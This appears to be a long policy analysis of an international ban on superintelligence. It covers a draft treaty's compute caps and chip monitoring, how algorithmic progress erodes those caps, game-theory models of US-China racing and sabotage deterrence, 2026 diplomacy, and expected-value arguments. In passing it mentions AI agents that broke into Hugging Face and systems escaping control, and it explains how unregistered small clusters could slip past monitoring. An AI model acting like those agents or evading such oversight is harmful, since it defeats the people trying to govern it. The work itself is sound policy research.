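Vermeer also expected a moratorium to fail unless people agreed on the risks, and noted that even many signatories of the 2023 open letter had ignored the pause it asked for. Nuclear planners could describe in detail how a war would start and what it would destroy. He thought descriptions of an AI catastrophe were far less precise and therefore a weak basis for agreement, though an incident that made the danger plain to the public might change this.

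### An "IAEA for AI"

In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested that an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency should oversee AI. Hatz reviewed 43 works and found that they often used the agency as a model. The works fell into four groups, on military strategy, international institutions, domestic safety rules and the early history of nuclear control.

Most works that discussed an "IAEA for AI" also stressed problems with the idea. The IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules, and software is much harder to track than uranium. AI may also develop faster than an international body can respond, and private companies do most of the work on it. Governments after 1945 had seen what an atomic bomb did to Hiroshima, but nothing comparable has happened with AI.

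Hatz argues that such differences can make the nuclear analogy instructive, though critics often conclude from them that it is useless. If we find that a policy worked for uranium because uranium is physical, we also learn why it would fail for software and what to look for instead. Several researchers reasoned this way in moving from the agency's inspections to computer chips. Hatz adds that nuclear history supplies a vocabulary for describing rivalry between states. It also makes radical proposals easier to discuss, since American officials once seriously offered to hand their bombs to an international authority.

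This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it gives only limited support for arguing from it. If the comparison is useful because the cases differ, it can't also be evidence that the same measures would work for AI. Hatz herself notes that we can't rerun history under other conditions, and that there has been only one nuclear age to learn from.

### Chips in place of uranium

The main attempt to rebuild nuclear-style control relies on AI chips as a chokepoint, a production step with so few suppliers that governments can use it to restrict a whole technology. Nvidia designs the great majority of these chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors and depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Two or three companies dominate the fast memory that AI chips need. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China is developing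 its own supply chain but still think inspectors could monitor the production of new chips fairly easily. Finding the chips that companies have already sold would be much harder.

Even proponents of comparing AI chips to uranium recognise the comparison's limits. Hatz reports that Girish Sastry and colleagues, who set out the case for governing AI through computing hardware, pointed out that chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, and that releasing a trained model has no nuclear equivalent. Cheating could also be quicker with chips. A country with reactor fuel needs time and equipment to enrich it much further for a bomb, but a data centre that runs models for customers can start training a new one without any visible change to the building.

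### The draft treaty

MIRI's draft of November 2025 is the most detailed plan for using this chokepoint to enforce a ban. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all countries, and either could veto its decisions. The halt would last until researchers had a record of success in making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend, which the drafters think could take decades. They cite a precedent for nearly every article, but caution that a precedent shows only that governments can adopt a measure, not that it will work for AI.

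The draft treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who would examine the code and data and allow only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate cap of 10^23 would apply to further training of models that existed before the treaty. A technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

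The main cap is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders bill and about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. The drafters count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded the cap by mid-2025. They cite two treaties as precedents. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Neither precedent is wholly encouraging. Arguments over how to measure explosions kept the test treaty from taking effect until 1990, though both sides said they would observe the limit in the meantime. Japan abandoned the naval limits at the end of 1936 and built the largest battleships in history.

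Within 120 days, every member would have to register all groups of connected chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Owners would keep their chips but have to house them in declared facilities.

The drafters chose the number 16 to fit the training limits. Running at half their maximum speed with low-precision arithmetic, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They would reach 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in two years. Someone with an unregistered cluster could therefore do a small training run, but a run large enough to break the ban would take years.

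The draft's precedents for registering chips are the lists of warships that countries exchanged in 1922 and the site diagrams that the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged under a 1991 arms treaty. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory and check what registered chips were doing, using cameras, measurements of power use and people on site. The precedents for this monitoring are the UN nuclear agency's 1,400 surveillance cameras and the resident inspectors at American nuclear power stations. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off. For suspicious sites, the draft adopts the Chemical Weapons Convention's short-notice inspections, which have never been used.

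The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips and on ways to spread training over many small sites. Officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. The drafters think this is manageable because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Szilard's secrecy plan involved far fewer people and still failed, though he had no law behind him.

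The draft's precedents are weakest for research controls, which the rest of the plan depends on. The closest legal precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private citizen, unless the government decided otherwise. Nobody knows whether this rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. The draft also cites the Asilomar conference, where scientists accepted restrictions that most of them expected to be short, and the American export rules on encryption, which failed.

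### How a threshold erodes

A 150-kiloton explosion did as much damage in 1990 as in 1974, but a training run of a fixed size produces a more capable model each year because developers keep finding better methods and data. Reaching a given capability therefore takes fewer computing operations each year.

Suppose a capability takes 10^26 operations today and efficiency triples every year, the rate the draft treaty assumes. After five years, developers would need 1/3^5, or 1/243, as many operations. That is about 4 × 10^23, which is below the treaty's ban threshold of 10^24. The starting point is realistic, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges that the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10^26 operations.

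The rate of three may be too low. The same report gives a range of two to six, from a 2024 study, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of about six. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), the research group Epoch AI gives a best guess of ten, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly models trained with less computing reach a level that others have already reached. This rate matters most for a cap, and at the estimated 60, the computing needed would halve every two months.

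The ban threshold is 100 times below the starting point, and the monitoring threshold is 10,000 times below it. The yearly rate determines how long a capability takes to fall below each threshold.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source of the rate | Years until a 10^26 capability falls below the ban (10^24) | Years until it falls below monitoring (10^22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 6.6 | 13.3 |
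| 3 times | Draft treaty | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6 times | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 60 times | MIRI's catch-up estimate | 1.1 | 2.2 |

By Epoch AI's best guess, the capability would need only 10^21 operations after five years. Sixteen H100s could perform that many in under 18 hours, and nobody would have to register them.

This example concerns capabilities that already exist. The treaty would let people keep using existing models and aims to prevent much more capable ones, which might take far more computing to train. Nobody knows how much a dangerous model would take, but if it took 10^28 operations with today's methods, or 10,000 times the cap, the last column would give the time until somebody could train it without exceeding the cap.

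The past rate of algorithmic progress may also overstate the rate under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some of the most important improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In its experiments, replacing an older design with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, made training about 6 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Much of the apparent progress may therefore have come from using a few good ideas at ever larger scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the gains would have been far smaller if computing had not grown. A cap would stop that growth, so it might also slow the algorithmic progress that would weaken the cap over time.

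Relying on this would be risky. Epoch AI points out that the experiments used tiny models and that the results were extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. The experiments also left out improvements in data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the recent progress. One such improvement is to train a small model on the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities for about 3 per cent of the computing. Since the treaty would leave today's large models in use, people could keep training small models on their output.

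To counter erosion, the treaty lets its technical body lower the caps, at first for 30 days and then permanently if neither the United States nor China objects. But a lower cap requires inspectors to look for smaller groups of chips. If the registration threshold had to fall threefold each year, it would go from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to less than a single chip after three. Ordinary computers would eventually be powerful enough to matter. The drafters doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and say that it would be morally undesirable to try.

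The other answer is to stop the improvements, so the draft restricts research. Scher and colleagues call this controversial and normally a bad idea, but see no alternative if the halt is to last. The controls would have to work very well. Even if they cut the yearly gain from tenfold to twofold, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would fall below the ban's threshold in under seven years, and the drafters are planning for a halt of decades.

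The drafters acknowledge that the world would give up beneficial uses of more capable AI, the United States would lose its lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They also accept that inspections could expose secrets and that governments could misuse their power to monitor chips and researchers. But they argue that a race to superintelligence would carry a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because a handful of people might end up controlling it. They also say the research controls can be narrow, with medical and other specialised work exempt. Keeping them narrow may be harder than they suggest, because the draft counts the selection and production of training data among the methods used to create frontier models, and many companies prepare data for ordinary purposes.

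### Is it too early?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has compared worrying about how to control superintelligence to worrying in 1925 about how to control jet airliners. Nobody knew then how such an aircraft would work. Engineers later made jets very safe by building engines, testing them and learning from failures. Rules written in advance would have contributed little.

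Part of this objection is hard to answer. A regulator in 1925 who wanted to prevent fast aircraft might have limited the size of piston engines, which would not have covered jets. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty has the same weakness, because a new approach to AI might need far less computing than today's. The Asilomar scientists also took precautions against organisms that never appeared.

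The comparison is weaker on what happens when something goes wrong. A jet crash kills the people on board and perhaps some on the ground, but investigators can then recover the wreckage and warn other airlines. Waiting for a disaster before acting assumes that enough people will survive to learn from it. Supporters of a ban think the first serious failure of a superintelligence might leave nobody able to try again.

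That reply depends on smaller failures not coming first, or not teaching us enough. Some have already happened, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents. It killed no one and gave the agents' developers a good deal to study, which is roughly how LeCun would expect engineers to learn. But it also shows that AI is past the stage aviation had reached in 1925. And what people learn from controlling a weaker system may not apply to one that can defeat the same controls.

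Barnett makes a different case for acting early, one that doesn't require certainty about the danger. He asks which developments would take away a government's ability to stop AI later, and how easily anyone could reverse them. Companies' political influence and flaws in chip monitoring are reversible. Recovering chips once they have spread worldwide would be difficult. Undoing a discovery that makes training cheaper, or the release of a dangerous model, would be almost impossible. Because nobody can tell in advance when such a change has gone too far, he thinks governments that wait for a clear signal may get it too late.

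He therefore recommends steps well short of a ban, such as tracking chips, limiting their production to a few manufacturers and requiring companies to report what their models can do. MIRI wants a halt, so it has an interest in presenting these steps as modest. Chips that must prove their location in order to work would intrude considerably on their owners. Still, someone who agrees with LeCun that a ban would be premature could support many of these steps, because they would leave the decision on a ban open.

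### What 2026 changed

Vermeer thought that a frightening incident might produce the missing agreement about AI. The break-ins of 2026 only partly did so. They prompted new bills, but they did far less damage than the bombing of Hiroshima, and governments still disagree about what they are trying to prevent.

The incidents also exposed a gap in the draft treaty. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models that OpenAI had already trained, so a cap on training would not have stopped them, and the treaty would let people keep using such models. The drafters accepted this in 2025 because they didn't think existing models could help much in building a superintelligence. By August 2026 Barnett was warning that companies were racing to automate AI research, and he counts any model that can substantially speed up that research as dangerous in its own right. If such a model already exists,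 inspectors would have to check how people use AI as well as how they train it, even on clusters of only a few chips. Barnett thinks this might be prohibitively difficult.

The spread of open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained files for anyone to download, makes this worse. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can withdraw it or restrict who uses it, but no government can get back a model that thousands of people have downloaded. For models that are already public, the draft treaty tries only to limit how much further people train them. The longer governments wait, the more capable the publicly available models will be.

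## Would rival states keep to a ban?

Even if inspectors could monitor every large data centre, a ban would last only as long as the United States and China preferred keeping it to breaking it. The usual objection is that they never would, because a country that continues gets superintelligence first if the other stops, and avoids falling behind if the other continues. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argued along these lines after the Statement on Superintelligence came out. He pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive has announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes his warning that a halt by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

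The argument assumes that the winner of the race will be glad to have won.

### How the answer depends on the risk

Suppose two evenly matched states, A and B, each decide whether to stop or continue developing superintelligence. A state that builds it first and keeps control of it gains 10 points, while its rival loses 10. If both stop, both score 0. If both continue, they are equally likely to build it first. But the state that builds it first may lose control of it, in which case both states lose 100 points.

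Each cell gives A's score and then B's. If the risk of losing control is 2 per cent, a state that continues alone has an expected score of 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100, or 7.8 points.

| Risk of losing control: 2% | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 0, 0 | −11.8, 7.8 |
| A continues | 7.8, −11.8 | −2, −2 |

Whatever B does, A scores more by continuing, and the same is true for B. So both continue and each scores −2, although each would have scored 0 if both had stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and critics of a ban have this game in mind. A treaty could hold in it only if the penalty for cheating were large enough to cancel the gain.

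The scores change a great deal if the risk is 20 per cent.

| Risk of losing control: 20% | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 0, 0 | −28, −12 |
| A continues | −12, −28 | −20, −20 |

If B stops, A now loses 12 points by continuing, so neither state has a reason to break a ban that the other is keeping. But if A expects B to continue, A should continue too, because stopping alone wouldn't make B's system any safer. The outcome is therefore stable whether both states stop or both continue, and which one happens depends on what each expects the other to do.

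With these invented numbers, the game changes when the risk passes about 9 per cent. If loss of control meant losing 1,000 points, it would change at about 1 per cent. Governments act on the risk they believe in, so the game changes only if both believe the risk is above the threshold. If A puts the risk at 20 per cent and B puts it at 2 per cent, and the threshold is 9 per cent, B will continue whatever A does. A can predict this, so it will continue as well.

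### A model of self-interest

Roussel and colleagues work out a fuller version of this calculation. Two of the seven authors are at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. In their model, a front-runner and a laggard each choose to race or to pause. If the winner has raced, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe for everyone, and if it has paused there is none. The result depends on four quantities:

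- The capability gap is the front-runner's lead, which sets its chance of winning.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser benefits as much as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence is measured against a safe win, which is worth 1.
- Technological uncertainty is the extent to which luck can outweigh a lead.

In an example with two evenly matched states, a winner's advantage of 1 and low uncertainty (0.1), each state has a 50 per cent chance of a safe win if both pause, and so scores 0.5. A state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning to 82 per cent and scores 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C), where C is the harm from a catastrophe. Racing scores 0.57 if C is 1, so the state will race, but only 0.08 if C is 5, so it will keep to the pause.

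The paper's formulas give these thresholds for evenly matched states:

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | A state pauses if its rival pauses when C is above | A state pauses even if its rival races when C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Below the lower threshold, both states race, which the paper calls Preemption. Above the higher one, both pause, which it calls Safe Harmony. Between them is Trust, where each state pauses only if it expects the other to, as in the 20 per cent table. Anything that makes losing the race less bad, such as a believable promise to share the benefits, lowers both thresholds.

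A large lead makes another outcome possible, Subversion, in which the front-runner pauses and the laggard races. Suppose the front-runner would have an 88 per cent chance of winning if both made the same choice, and C is 2. The front-runner pauses because it will probably win anyway and has little to gain from taking risks. The laggard races because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12 per cent to 38 per cent. The country that is behind may therefore be harder to keep in an agreement, which is a problem for Americans who assume that their lead would let them set the terms.

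The model supports less than the paper's title suggests. When both states pause, one of them still ends up with a safe superintelligence. That fits a successful moratorium, but under a permanent ban neither state would get superintelligence, and both would have to be content with what they already have. Somebody also always wins in the model, so its "uncertainty" doesn't include the chance that superintelligence is impossible.

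A larger problem is that the model holds the risk at 15 per cent and varies how bad extinction is relative to how good winning is. Hardly any government would think extinction is only twice as bad as winning is good. Leaders who want to race mostly think a catastrophe is unlikely. The model can't easily represent their view, because it ties the speed a state gains by racing to the risk it takes. If the risk shrinks, so does the reward for racing. A government that thinks it can move fast and stay safe would reject the model's assumptions.

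Roussel and colleagues list other limits of their model. Its states choose once, while real governments could pause now and race later. It has only two competitors, and adding more would probably leave less room for a pause. Each state in the model knows how far ahead or behind it is, and both consider catastrophe equally bad. The race ends with the first superintelligence, although in reality the loser might still build its own. The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker, while an American president has to think about the next election. Even if a moratorium were in both countries' interest, they might be unable to verify it.

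The paper cites several signs that governments are taking the danger more seriously: the 2023 open letter, surveys in which most Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity, President Biden's executive order on AI safety, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The evidence shows that officials worry about AI, but they may still think that losing to a rival would be worse.

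### Can the leader make a believable promise?

A country that expects to win the AI race also has to worry about what its rivals will do before it wins. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers whether the United States could reassure rivals such as China and Russia by promising not to use very powerful AI to threaten any other country's survival. The United States could still build that AI, and the promise would be meant to keep China or Russia from starting a war to stop it from getting so far ahead.

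They analyse the promise as a three-step game. The American government, which may be peaceful or aggressive, sends a signal of its intentions. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the United States gains an overwhelming advantage and decides whether to use it.

But an aggressive government would send the same signal and wait. Spending money up front to show good faith doesn't help, because an aggressive government has even more to gain from avoiding an early war, so it would spend the money too. A promise is believable only if the government would lose more by breaking it than it would gain from domination. The penalty for breaking most promises is a damaged reputation, which may mean little to a country that no longer needs anyone's cooperation. A financial penalty that looks enormous today could be trivial after AI has multiplied the American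 economy. And the leaders who made the promise may lose an election or change their minds once they have the power.

A rival has less reason to attack if it is unsure that the United States will get a decisive advantage. Suppose it counts American domination as a loss of 100 points and a preventive war as a loss of 30. It should attack only if it puts the chance of being dominated above 30 per cent. If it is certain that the United States will get the advantage, and thinks there is an even chance that Washington would use it, it attacks. Now suppose it sees a 60 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible at all and, if it is, a 70 per cent chance that the United States will get it. The chance of being dominated is then 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 21 per cent, so it should not attack. A partly convincing American promise not to use the advantage may be enough for a rival with doubts like these,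 or for one that expects to catch up in a few years.

Patell and Guest suggest several modest steps, such as giving Congress more say over a first strike and training AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty. They doubt that any one of these would be enough. Their bolder ideas include housing a large number of American AI chips in a country the United States doesn't control. American companies could use them remotely, but the host country could destroy the chips if the United States attacked anyone. They concede that Washington is very unlikely to accept anything like this today.

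A ban would avoid part of this problem, because no country would have an overwhelming advantage while the ban held. Each government would have to check what the other was building, which is hard, but it wouldn't have to predict how the other would behave with power that no country has ever had. But if the United States stopped only after it had built a long lead, China would have to worry about how quickly American development could resume.

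### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states could hold each other back without much trust. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang, who then headed the data company Scale AI, is now Meta's chief AI officer. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state tried to dominate the others with superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with spies and cyberattacks on training runs and go as far as bombing data centres. The paper argues that the expectation of sabotage would deter every state from trying.

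In the 2 per cent table, a state gains 7.8 points by continuing alone. If it would lose 5 points when its attempt was sabotaged, its rival would need about a 61 per cent chance of stopping the attempt before continuing would lose points on average. So sabotage could keep states to a ban even if governments thought losing control was unlikely. Supporters can also argue that frightened governments will consider sabotage whether or not anyone writes a doctrine about it, and that clear warnings would make it less dangerous.

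Deterrence works only if each side can recognise a bid for dominance in time. Radar can detect a missile launch, but a training run for superintelligence may look like one for a slightly better chatbot, and the decisive advance might be an algorithm that no satellite can see. A government may therefore act too late because it waited for certainty, or attack an ordinary commercial project out of fear.

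Mutual assured destruction also required less of the countries involved. They threatened to retaliate after a nuclear attack, when they would have had little left to lose. Under MAIM, a state would have to strike first, in peacetime, at a nuclear-armed country that had not yet harmed anyone. The target might doubt the threat, and it might retaliate if attacked. It is also unclear whether a state would need to take that risk. Patell and Guest point out that a rival with superintelligence could dominate a nuclear power only if it could limit the damage from nuclear retaliation to a level it would accept, which would be technically very difficult.

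Sabotage may also only delay a programme. The computer worm Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around 2010. Iran replaced them and later enriched far more uranium. After the 2025 bombing, it kept inspectors out. A country that feared attacks on its data centres would have similar reasons to hide or bury them, and a company that had copied its model elsewhere could resume work once it found more chips.

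MAIM seems most useful as a last resort for enforcing an agreement that already defines what is forbidden. Without such an agreement, two governments could sincerely disagree about whether a bid for dominance had begun.

### Agreement after vulnerability

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted limits on their nuclear weapons only once each could do terrible damage to the other. The 1946 talks failed while only the United States had nuclear weapons. In 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, the two countries and Britain banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The United States still had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, but Soviet missiles could already reach American cities. The two superpowers capped their long-range missiles in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal. On the same day, they signed a treaty restricting defences against such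 missiles, which deliberately left both exposed to attack.

Vulnerability alone was not enough to make the superpowers limit their arsenals. They had been able to devastate each other for roughly a decade before they set any caps, and the 1972 caps applied to launchers, so both sides kept adding warheads to each missile. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz summarises, expect the same difficulty with AI. They think a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability between AI powers would mean and what they would gain from mutual restraint.

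If superintelligence is as dangerous as campaigners believe, the United States and China are already vulnerable to the same accident. Neither would have to catch up with the other before both had a reason to accept a ban, as the Soviet Union had to with nuclear weapons. But the two governments aren't convinced of the danger, since nobody has yet seen a superintelligence, let alone lost control of one.

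### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China made a few written commitments on AI in September 2026, when Xi Jinping visited Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both official versions, which are nearly identical (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026).

The governments set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The next exchange of views is due by November. The American text uses the term "super intelligence", but that is Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the talks aren't specifically about the systems that campaigners want to ban.

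China's vice premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had already held a first session during trade talks that week, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Taiwan's *United Daily News* reported that the next session would take place on 27 November, but it is unclear whether it did. The governments have not explained which incidents they would report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that, as of mid-November, they had not announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

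Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up that hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the test ban. The hotline agreement did not limit any weapons, and the test ban grew out of years of separate negotiations.

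The claims about the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November are more ambitious but rest on what officials said afterwards. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, but said in the same sentence that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". This second rule is much narrower, since it might still let a drone choose its own target. No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi urged both countries to keep AI under human control, but presents this as his own remark and mentions no agreement on military AI. As Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in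 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side has explained how the rule would work. By contrast, when Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House included the agreement in its written account of the meeting.

Trump also said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", but he gave no details, and at the same press conference he said that "whoever wins SI wins". Frudd (2026) quotes both remarks in *Bessent*, along with Bessent's view that the United States "must stay ahead". Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

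American officials are therefore still talking as if the race were worth winning, and the two governments have announced no limits on what either may build. The incident channel could matter more than it seems to, because it might change what both governments believe about the risk. If each told the other when its AI systems escaped control, both would have better evidence. But such reports could also reveal how far ahead a country was. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, found that competitors who know more about each other's progress may take greater risks to win. The most useful reports would therefore describe what went wrong and reveal as little as possible about what the system could do.

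## Does a risk of extinction justify a ban?

Even if the United States, China and every other country kept to a ban on superintelligence, the ban could be a mistake, because people would lose whatever good the technology might have done. Such losses can be large even when few people notice them, as they were with nuclear power.

One way to weigh the losses against the danger is to compare expected values, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. By that standard, delaying superintelligence is worthwhile if

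Δp × V > B + R

Here Δp is how much the delay lowers the probability that AI wipes out humanity, and V is the value of everything extinction would destroy. B is the value of the benefits people miss while they wait. R is the expected harm from other dangers that AI would have reduced in the meantime. A critic of a ban, writing in *Persuasion*, counts asteroid strikes, runaway climate change and the collapse of electrical grids among these dangers.

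A high risk does not by itself justify a delay, because waiting improves safety only by Δp, the amount the risk falls. If AI built today would have a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, and AI built in ten years would have the same chance, the only benefit of waiting is ten more years of ordinary life.

### Counting people now alive

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.75 per cent of the world's population. Suppose, very optimistically, that a safe superintelligence would have saved all of them and given everyone the same long life. If it were delayed by a year, 0.75 per cent of people would die before they could benefit, so the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile.

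If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of those deaths, and we count every life equally, a fall of 0.075 points would be enough. The result therefore depends mostly on how much AI would improve medicine and how quickly safety research would reduce the risk. Other threats to humanity's survival matter little over a single year, because ordinary illness kills far more people in expectation.

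### Counting future generations

The calculation changes if we also count people who don't exist yet. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with the effect of delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. If each could support ten billion people, we would lose more than 10^13 potential lives for every second we delayed settling them.

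Bostrom concluded that lowering the risk of extinction matters more than developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny share of the time available, while extinction wastes all of it. He calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. For example, if humanity's future would otherwise last a billion years, 1 per cent of it is 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by a millionth of a percentage point.

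This leaves out R, which matters a great deal. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a one in ten chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century. His estimates for pandemics and other dangers add up to roughly 8 per cent, or about 0.08 per cent a year. If a safe superintelligence would end those dangers, each year without it carries a 0.08 per cent chance of losing the whole future. To make up for that, a delay would have to lower the risk from AI by about 0.08 percentage points a year.

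This test is still easier to meet than the 0.75 points for people now alive, but only by a factor of about nine. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) derives a similar timing rule, under which humanity should wait until another year of safety work would lower the risk from AI by less than that year's risk from everything else. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble.

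### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for faster economic growth. In the simpler of two models in *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposed that using advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, but carries a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. He calls the risk figure completely made up. After T years, consumption per person has grown from c₀ to c₀ × e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT), where g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk. People should keep using the AI until

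v(c) = g/δ

The left side, v, is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones defines it as u(c) / (u′(c) × c), where u(c) is the well-being a person gets from consuming c and u′(c) is the well-being that one more unit adds. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. With 10 per cent growth (g) and a 1 per cent risk (δ), g/δ is 10. AI is therefore worth using at first, but people should stop using it once they are rich enough for v to reach 10.

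How long that takes depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. If γ is 1, doubling someone's income always adds the same amount of well-being. Then v rises with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption must grow by a factor of e^4, or about 55, to raise v from 6 to 10. This takes 40 years, over which the total risk of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 per cent.

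If γ is 2, extra consumption loses its value much faster. With today's consumption set at 1, v equals 7c − 1, so it reaches 10 when consumption has grown by only 57 per cent. People should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, g/δ is 5, which is below today's v of 6, so they should stop immediately whether γ is 1, 2 or 3.

In this model, neither the size of the population nor the weight given to the future affects the answer. Faster growth and extinction would both affect every later generation, so counting more people raises the benefit and the harm equally. Bostrom reached a different result because he compared extinction with a delay, which only postpones the benefits.

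Jones's second model is closer to a choice between building superintelligence and banning it for good. Humanity faces the whole risk at once, and if it survives, growth rises permanently from 2 to 10 per cent. Jones also considers an AI that makes consumption infinite, and one that doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk of extinction that would be worth accepting.

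| γ | Growth of 10% | Infinite consumption | Growth of 10% and doubled lifespan | Infinite consumption and doubled lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

When γ is above 1, consumption can raise well-being only up to a ceiling, and people in rich countries are already fairly close to it. For them, even infinite wealth would justify only a small risk of death. Longer life doesn't lose its value in the same way, so it justifies a much larger risk. The case for building superintelligence therefore depends far more on medical advances than on economic growth, at least for people who are already well off. People in poor countries, where extra consumption is worth more, might reasonably accept a higher risk for growth alone.

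Giving the distant future more weight lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings only wealth. If AI also lengthens lives, giving the distant future more weight raises the acceptable risk, because every later generation would live longer too. In one of Jones's examples, the acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent, partly because the population grows faster when fewer people die. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50 per cent.

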